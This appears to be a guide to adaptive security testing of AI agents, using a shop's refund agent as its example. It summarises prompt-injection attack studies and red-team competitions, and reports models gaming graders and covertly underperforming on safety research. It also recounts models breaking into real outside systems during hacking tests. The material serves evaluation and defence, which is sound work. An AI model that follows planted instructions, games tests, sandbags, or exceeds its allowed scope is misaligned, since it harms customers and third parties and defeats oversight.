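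*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave an early demonstration that attacks can succeed more often when they are adapted to a particular model. CAISI staff planted instructions in material that an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read during simulated office work. The strongest existing attack took over the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, which succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank and a travel service.

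That model is long out of date, but later defences have failed in the same way. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes how researchers retested twelve published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but attacks that could adapt beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

A near-zero attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret if it comes from fixed attacks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Gemma model to ignore planted instructions, which cut the attack success rate on a public test set from 39.5% to 1.0%. The paper states that it considered only attacks written without reference to the model under test. The method may be good, but the 1.0% does not show how well it would work against an attacker who keeps trying.

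### Setting up an adaptive test

The tester should settle the terms before the first attack. To test for false promises, the shop could write down the following:

| Decision | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Access | A customer with one genuine order, who can send emails and attachments and read the replies but cannot see the prompt |
| Goal | A written promise of money the shop does not owe |
| Budget | Up to 64 attempts on each of 100 orders |
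| Revision | After each failure, the attacker reads the reply and rewrites the message, and all records return to their starting state |
| Success | The agent promises more than the order record allows |
| Report | The share of orders on which an attack has succeeded after 1, 10 and 64 attempts |

What an attacker can see may change the test result considerably. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, with 150 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could see the target's reasoning and in none when it could not. The shop's customers see only the agent's replies, so the test attacker should normally see only those too.

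A fixed budget keeps testers from stopping early when they want the agent to pass. The attacker can be a person or another language model. Using a model makes thousands of attempts practical, though people may think of approaches that the model does not try.

Testers should judge whether an attack succeeded by what the agent did. For agents that operate a computer, *SIR* (2026) uses a program to check whether the agent carried out the planted command while still working on the user's task. The shop can likewise use a script to check the payment records when the attacker's goal is a refund. When the goal is a promise, the only evidence is the text of the agent's reply. A script could compare every sum the agent mentions with the order record, but a person would have to look for promises that name no sum.

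### How much revision changes the result

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read web pages. Most of the attacks in its collection were instructions that someone had planted on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions had no outside effects. The team defined success before each test.

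The attacker tried the original instruction first. If that failed, one language model analyzed the failure and another rewrote the instruction. The second model could change the instruction's wording, format or position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The attacker also kept a record of the strategies it had tried and gave extra weight to those it had used less, so that its attempts were not all variations of one idea.

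Seven agents faced the same 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded. The last two columns split the results for adapted attacks by whether the attacker wanted to change only the agent's answer or also something in its environment, such as a file or a message.

| Agent's model | Original attack | After adaptation | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change the environment |
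|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Ranking the models by their results on the original attacks was also misleading. Those attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at about a quarter of the rate for Claude Sonnet 5, but after adaptation GPT-5.5's rate was more than twice Sonnet's. Kimi K2 looked nearly as safe as GPT-5.5 against the original attacks but was the most vulnerable of the seven models after adaptation. A buyer who relied on replayed attacks could easily have chosen a more vulnerable model.

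Every agent was easier to mislead in its answers than in its actions. This suggests the shop is right to worry about false promises, which take only a misleading reply. It should still separately test attempts to obtain a payment, because averaging the results for both goals would hide the difference.

Asking a model whether a page contains an attack is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Chen and colleagues tested the same models as detectors and as working agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked only to look for one.

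Attackers can also spread an attack over several steps. In *Conartist* (2026), single-step attacks on two agents that operate computers never succeeded, and hand-written attacks succeeded in 3% and 6% of cases. An attacker that adapted over several steps succeeded in 32% of cases against an agent built on Qwen3.5-Plus and 23% against one built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### What large numbers of human attackers found

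Public competitions bring in far more people than a company could hire. In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran one in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes across 22 models and 44 scenarios. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks, planted in material the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

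The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. Most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. These results come from an earlier generation of models, but they made it hard to treat a single failed attack as evidence of security.

A later competition focused on indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. This requirement is sensible because a user who notices an attack may be able to undo the damage.

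The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%), so its 0.5% rate does not mean it was safe in 99.5% of scenarios. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended. One group of 63 nearly identical messages worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to study the shop's agent.

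Attacks that had worked on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, were especially likely to work on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who wants a demanding set of starting attacks should therefore collect them from models that are hard to break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the related lesson that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers do.

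### Success over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of working at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. The shop cannot treat 2% as a small risk if a fraudster can open a new conversation after every refusal.

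The formula is a useful warning, but real attempts are not independent. Some targets are much harder than others, so an attack that has failed on one target will probably fail on it again. If an attack always works on 2% of orders and never on the rest, 50 attempts on the same order are no more likely to succeed than one.

CAISI's early tests show part of this effect. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% after 25 attempts. It would have been close to 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, but it stayed lower because some goals remained hard to reach.

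Revision has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure can make later attempts more likely to work. In the *BrowseSafe++* results, the formula is wrong in both directions. Applied to the success rates of the original attacks, it predicts that 64 attempts would succeed on 73% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, but the measured rate was 31%. For GPT-5.5, it predicts 27%, and the measured rate was 65%.

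A tester therefore has to measure success at several budgets instead of calculating it from one attempt. Testing for longer than seems necessary is also worthwhile. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack another copy of itself, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. A tester who stopped at 150 and applied the formula would have predicted about 26% within 320.

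### Newer models, and why their rates are hard to compare

Some recent models resist replayed attacks well. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

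Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, on 97 scenarios. A fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% of them, and their adaptive method raised this only to 6.2% with as many as 529 attempts. Three other adaptive methods did no better. This is an improvement since 2025, when adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

But the attacker may have been too weak, since Damianakis and Psounis used a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B, to write their attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts, but failed in 13% of scenarios when the attacker was equally capable. The stronger attacker made better use of what other agents in its team had found, and more convincingly presented the planted request as a necessary part of the user's task.

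| Model | Published success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Individual attempts by people |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | Scenarios that people broke at least once |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.2% | Scenarios broken within 529 attempts by a mid-sized model |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts by an equally capable model |
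| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts by the same attacker |

Readers cannot tell from this table which model is safest, because the results differ in unit, number of attempts and attacker. The unit alone can change the reported rate considerably. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but the organisers reported an average of 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions.

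The attacker's goal differs as well. Kurakin and colleagues planted instructions for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. They did this to test whether the model would follow a planted instruction when it had no other reason to refuse. They also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. A model might resist more often if the action were plainly harmful, but the refund agent issues refunds all day, so a fraudulent one may not look harmful either.

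The same model can be much safer in one setting than another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

Testing models with the same attacker can still favour some of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns readers to compare models carefully because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. The attacks may therefore exploit Claude's weaknesses better than other models' weaknesses, which would make the other models look safer than they are.

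If the shop is choosing between two models, it should test both in its own scaffold, with the same goals, attempt budget and choice of attackers. The attacker should adapt to each model from scratch. A vendor's published rate can help the shop decide which models to try, but only if the vendor states how it calculated that rate.

### Looking for violations through conversation

The attacks described so far are meant to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. An agent can also break its own rules while helping with a legitimate request, and an adaptive tester can search for that too. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a customer and look for such violations.

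The test agent booked flights under 20 rules, such as asking for confirmation before a change and keeping internal prices secret. The auditor could see only the conversation. During training, the auditor earned a reward when the agent broke a rule, but little or no reward for finding the same violation again. It lost reward for messages that did not sound like a customer's. The agent did not change, so any improvement came from better auditing.

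The team then tested the auditor on 50 new customer scenarios, and it found violations of 12 of the 20 rules. A larger model without the training found seven, and a fixed set of scripted conversations found one. In one conversation, the auditor asked for a flight without naming the departure city. The agent correctly asked for the city, but it also ran a search without it.

Language models had judged compliance with four of the rules during training. Mishra and colleagues compared those judgements with human labels and found that they agreed in only 40% of cases. One auditor had learned to exploit the errors. Its reported violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked the agent's actions confirmed none of them. Re-scoring every rule with programs reduced the best result from 12 to 11. An adaptive tester will exploit a faulty judge as readily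 as a faulty agent, so the shop should check its judge before it rewards anyone for successes.

Many of the rules that the auditor never broke applied only to late steps, such as making a booking. Over 90% of the agent's actions were searches, and it rarely reached a booking. In one case, the auditor asked about a group of eight, but the agent never tried to book, so the test could not show whether it would enforce the passenger limit. A report on the refund agent should therefore state how many conversations reached a payment, since a clean record means little if the agent never got that far.

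The scripted conversations did as well as the trained auditor once an expert supplied the trigger for each rule. Fixed tests are efficient when someone already knows what to look for, and the shop can turn every violation an auditor finds into a fixed test. Training also helped less on τ-bench, the customer-service test, where it increased the number of rules found from two to three out of ten.

### Whether the attacker's access is realistic

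Some vendors may object that test attackers have advantages no criminal would have. In the indirect competition, participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues accept that this gives attackers more help than they would have in real life. Damianakis and Psounis point out that real attackers would also risk discovery with every failed attempt.

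The objection is right that none of these success rates predicts how many attacks the shop will suffer, which depends on how many people try and what they can gain. But it is a much weaker reason to dismiss the attacks, because a fraudster can buy something cheap from the shop to learn how the agent replies, or practise on another agent built on the same model. Attacks developed in one of CAISI's simulated settings worked in the others, and some competition attacks worked across many models.

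Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too reassuring, because the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and a better attacker could succeed more often.

A tester can also reduce the attacker's access and compare the results. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker has no prior knowledge of the conversation it targets, and its planted message has to work across many conversations. The shop could run one test with an ordinary customer's access and another in which the attacker has read the agent's prompt. If only the second attacker succeeds, the agent's safety depends on keeping the prompt secret, and prompts often leak.

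### What a failed search shows

Another fair objection is that failing to find an attack proves little, and the evidence largely supports it. Three weaker models found no attack against Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger one did. A wider search can also miss attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

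A search can still show how much effort an attack takes. Google DeepMind (2025) argues that because no model is immune, the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. If a capable attacker needs hundreds of attempts to obtain a €20 voucher, most fraudsters will look elsewhere, and the shop can block a customer who sends hundreds of suspicious messages. The argument is less reassuring for customer data, where one success may be worth a great deal of effort.

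A failed search is more informative if the tester reports what the attacker tried. Damianakis and Psounis recommend recording the number of different techniques that succeeded as well as the usual success rate. On one open model, the method with the highest success rate broke 84% of scenarios using 21 of 34 known techniques. Their own broadest method broke 43% but used 31 techniques. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses that the first method exposed would leave more kinds of attack unaddressed than one who fixed those exposed by the second.

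People and automated attackers complement each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker OpenAI trained to find prompt injections produced diverse and novel attacks, but that humans may find kinds it does not consider. The shop could use a model for most of its 6,400 attempts and pay a few experienced people to look for other kinds of attack.

The result also becomes outdated as attackers improve, even if nobody changes the agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted up to 150 attack attempts by Gemini 3.6 Flash in 76% of scenarios, but in only 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. Quarterly tests like those AIUC-1 requires can keep up only if the tester also updates the attacker.

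For the most serious harms, the shop should avoid depending on a search. If the refund tool can pay only the card that paid for the order, no wording can make it pay another. Weaker controls outside the model can also help. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 attacks that had worked on an unprotected agent and replayed them unchanged against three such defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still succeeded, and the figures could be higher for attacks revised to get around the defences. The defences also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

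### Harm without an attacker

Adversarial testing can miss failures that nobody is trying to cause. The customer with the damaged sofa wanted only the €540 he was owed, and the agent split the refund on its own. A tester who only attempts fraud might never play an honest but impatient customer.

Mishra and colleagues also tried a simulated customer that cooperated with the flight agent. It exposed violations of 12 rules, one more than the trained auditor after re-scoring. Because this customer completed bookings, it reached a step where the agent failed to disclose fare details, a violation the auditor had missed.

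Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to distrust planted instructions sometimes stopped in the middle of legitimate work. One had permission to change a password and could read the verification code it needed, but it asked the user for the code instead. Because an agent can also score well against attackers by refusing to act, Dhouib and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate of attacks alongside the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks.

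Filters have a similar drawback. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra as a detector of planted instructions, it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If a filter wrongly flagged the shop's emails at the same rate, it would hold up roughly 28,000 to 30,000 honest conversations a month. The shop should rerun its ordinary conversations after every change it makes to stop an attack, and count the customers who no longer get the refunds they are owed.

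## When the agent cheats on the test or recognises it

Even with enough runs and a capable attacker, a test can fail to measure how the agent will treat customers. This problem of construct validity can arise in three ways. The agent may pass in a way the tester did not intend. It may recognise the test and behave differently. Or the test environment may not be what its designers think, for example because a supposedly isolated copy can reach a live system.

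Running more tests does not help with any of these problems. If the refund agent follows the rules only when the customer's name is "Test Customer", even 30,000 test conversations without a violation are no evidence of how it treats a real customer.

### Passing by an unintended route

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. Whether the model meant to cheat does not matter, because the score is misleading either way. The paper divides cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer and that it would not have in real use. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

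Both could happen at the shop. A test order might contain a leftover note reading "should be refused", which no real order would have. Or the scoring script might count only card refunds, so an agent that pays €180 to the card and gives €360 in store credit would pass.

CAISI used a language model to search the records of its own past tests for cheating, and staff then checked every successful case it found.

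| Test | Unintended route | Models that succeeded this way | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (three cases), o3 (one) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software repairs | Looked up a later version of the code, which included the repair | o3 (two) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed a check, or added code that suited only the tests | o4-mini (five) | 0.2% |
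| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks in CAISI's own version | Produced the required effect without using the intended software flaw | Several, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

These shares are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases, and the models tested are now old. The shares are low on average, but on CVE-Bench several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. This suggests that the problem was in the tasks as well as the models, and testers can fix the tasks.

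Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, though no guess was right. Models also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that learned during training to pass tests without doing the work, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

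A pass also doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran a coding agent on 77 tasks with three recent models, three times each, and recorded its activity from outside the agent. Among the tasks where all three runs passed, the agent read the grading files in 7%, did something unrelated to the task in 18%, and did not use the developers' guidance in 17%. Opening a grading file does not prove that the agent used its contents, but the tester can no longer tell whether the agent could have passed without them.

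The agent's own log would not have been enough to find this out, because it records the command that runs a script but not the files the script opens. Bühler and colleagues therefore recorded activity at the operating-system level, which captures every program started, file opened and outside computer contacted.

One of their examples involves no cheating. The agent had to find the fabricated entries in a list of academic references. The lookups prescribed in its instructions were inconclusive, so it picked three entries because their identifiers looked odd and one database had no exact match for them. It was right and passed all nine tests. This is weak evidence that the agent verifies references, since a more careful forger would have used plausible identifiers.

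An agent that cheats usually passes without taking the steps that an honest pass requires, so the shop should read a sample of its passing runs as well as the failures. It should also include a few requests that the agent cannot properly fulfil, such as a refund on an order that does not exist. If the scorer marks one of these as "refund completed", either the agent or the scorer is at fault. The shop should keep the answers and the scoring script where the agent cannot read or change them.

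### Saying it is a test, and acting on it

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several such counts, some from a replay of real internal coding tasks and others from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model voiced awareness |
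|---|---|---|
| Original records of OpenAI's coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replay of those tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replay of those tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's output showed awareness of being tested far more often in Apollo's artificial scenarios than in the replay of real work, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The rate seems to be rising, since OpenAI's card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

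These counts do not show that awareness changed the models' behaviour. A model may write that it is probably in a test and then act as it would have otherwise. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

In the replay, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the difference, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had voiced such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though awareness that the models did not voice still could. Apollo ran its own tests of Astra and believed that, given the high rates of awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

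OpenAI also looks for "oversight gaming", in which a model's reasoning about how it will be graded appears to shape its behaviour and so undermines the result. OpenAI uses another model to check the reasoning for this, but acknowledges that the check cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

To establish cause, a tester has to change one feature of the test and compare the results. OpenAI did this in a study published in November 2026, although it was investigating a different problem. Since August, its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions in safety research and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

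*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes an experiment in which OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

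OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what accounted for the six-point gap:

| Runs included | Gap between the framings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The model's doubts about the work clearly correlate with the drop in performance, but they may not have caused it, because removing the runs in which it expressed doubts may also have removed the hardest or most sensitive tasks. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's view that excessive caution is the simplest explanation. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the model did not write down.

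thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reproduces an argument over what this means. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said the model seemed uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules, and that the drive behind this did not look malicious. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Nanda's point matters more to a tester, because a silent reduction in effort makes the results wrong whatever the motive.

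The study shows that a model can do noticeably different work when only the task's apparent purpose changes. A tester who used only the capabilities framing would have overestimated Astra's output on safety work by about 60%. The study does not show that Astra recognised it was being tested.

The shop can use the same design to check whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour. It could write each test conversation twice, once with an obviously invented customer and order and once with details like those in its real records, and compare how often the agent breaks a rule. If the true rates were 10% and 16%, the shop would need about 490 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clear difference would show that the artificial details affect the agent's behaviour. If the rates were the same, the agent might behave the same way whether or not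 it recognises a test, or it might have recognised both versions as tests.

### When the environment is not what its designers think

Mistakes in the test set-up are often mundane. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because the earlier runs had the wrong configuration. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to one Cybench puzzle in a configuration file left accessible to them. At the shop, the copy of the order system might still send emails through the live mail server, so real customers would receive the agent's test replies.

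In 2026, mistakes of this kind had much more serious results. In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. It later found a fourth. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had left internet access open.

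| Model | How it interpreted its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called the internet simulated and explained away signs that it was real | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name |
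| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated unrelated machines as part of the exercise | Tried eight times to end the task, but also broke into outside systems |

Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. By then it had run experiments on what Mythos 5 could recognise and what influenced its actions.

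In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. Although the model could recognise the evidence, it had clearly labelled only about 1% of the pieces that way during the incident.

In the second, researchers edited the record of the incident just before a harmful step and let the model continue from there. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the step stayed at around 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

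These edited records are imperfect copies of the original situation, and other models graded most of the results. But Anthropic compared versions that differed in one respect, so a grader's general strictness affects the comparison less. The agent's statements about its situation changed a great deal while its behaviour hardly changed, so a tester cannot rely on those statements. Asking the model directly did not give a clear answer either. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as private.

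OpenAI had disclosed a related incident shortly before Anthropic's first report. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. They compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the incident centred on very difficult problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym.

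### Misconfiguration, misaligned behaviour or both

Some security specialists see these cases mainly as failures to contain a program. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic agrees that properly isolated environments would have prevented its incidents. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Analysts in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* add that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting, and question whether the models were really escaping on their own.

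The last point is somewhat persuasive. The prompts included instructions to attack something, and Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. A refund agent has no such instruction, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

But misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by UK AISI, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

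Models also behaved very differently in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. In ordinary coding work that the agent could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

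Training a model to cheat on tests may also lead it to more harmful behaviour. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs.

The evidence supports both explanations. Isolation would have prevented the damage, and the models' behaviour determined what happened once isolation had failed. Anthropic now takes this position too. TechSpot quotes the company blaming a "failure of operational security" while conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

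How often the models would do this in reality is much less certain. In every simulated run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly treated some part of its surroundings as fake. Anthropic also used an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test.

A tester can check the environment before examining the agent. The shop should try to send an email and a payment out of the test copy and confirm that both fail. After each batch of tests, it should check the live records for anything that should not be there. Test accounts should hold no working passwords or card details, and the instructions should name the systems the agent may use.

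The agent also needs a permitted way to stop. The internal research model's problems began when its target machine shut down and it went looking for the machine elsewhere. Anthropic replayed that moment with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, and the model ended the task within four turns every time. The refund agent should be able to hand a conversation to staff when an order record is missing, and the test should include this case.

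Compliance also depends on where an instruction appears in the conversation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A tester who states the €200 limit and then immediately asks for €350 is therefore running an easy version of the test, so the shop should also try the request many messages after the agent last saw the rule.

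### Remedies and their limits

Reading the records of test runs is the most direct way to find all three problems, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This review found no other case as severe, but such reviews make mistakes. One of Anthropic's automated reviewers flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations, and about 50% when it could not. The shop's reviewer should therefore judge what the agent did before reading the agent's reasons.

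Tasks drawn from actual use are harder for an agent to recognise as tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks, keeping the earlier conversation unchanged and having each model produce the next turn while another model simulated the tool responses. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from a pair. The model wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the replays were indistinguishable from real records.

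The shop could replay its past customer emails in the same way. But this method tests one turn at a time, so it can miss an agent that goes wrong slowly over a long conversation. It also covers only situations that have already come up, and OpenAI warns that its internal tasks differ from what outside customers ask for.

Varying the wording of a test shows how much the result depends on that wording. In a simulated hacking exercise, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). A tester who tried only one version would have missed the difference. But each version needs enough runs of its own, and no tester can try every wording a customer might use.

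Developers keep held-out tests out of training to guard against models learning them. OpenAI wrote one after GPT-6 Astra finished training, to see whether models would respect a restriction they encountered during office work. Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Another new test gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the task. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show Astra would respect every boundary, and UK AISI's 60 attacks in a different exercise support that caution.

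A held-out test, like a checklist, covers only situations its author thought of. Anthropic had never tested an agent on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so its checks before release gave no warning of the incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures.

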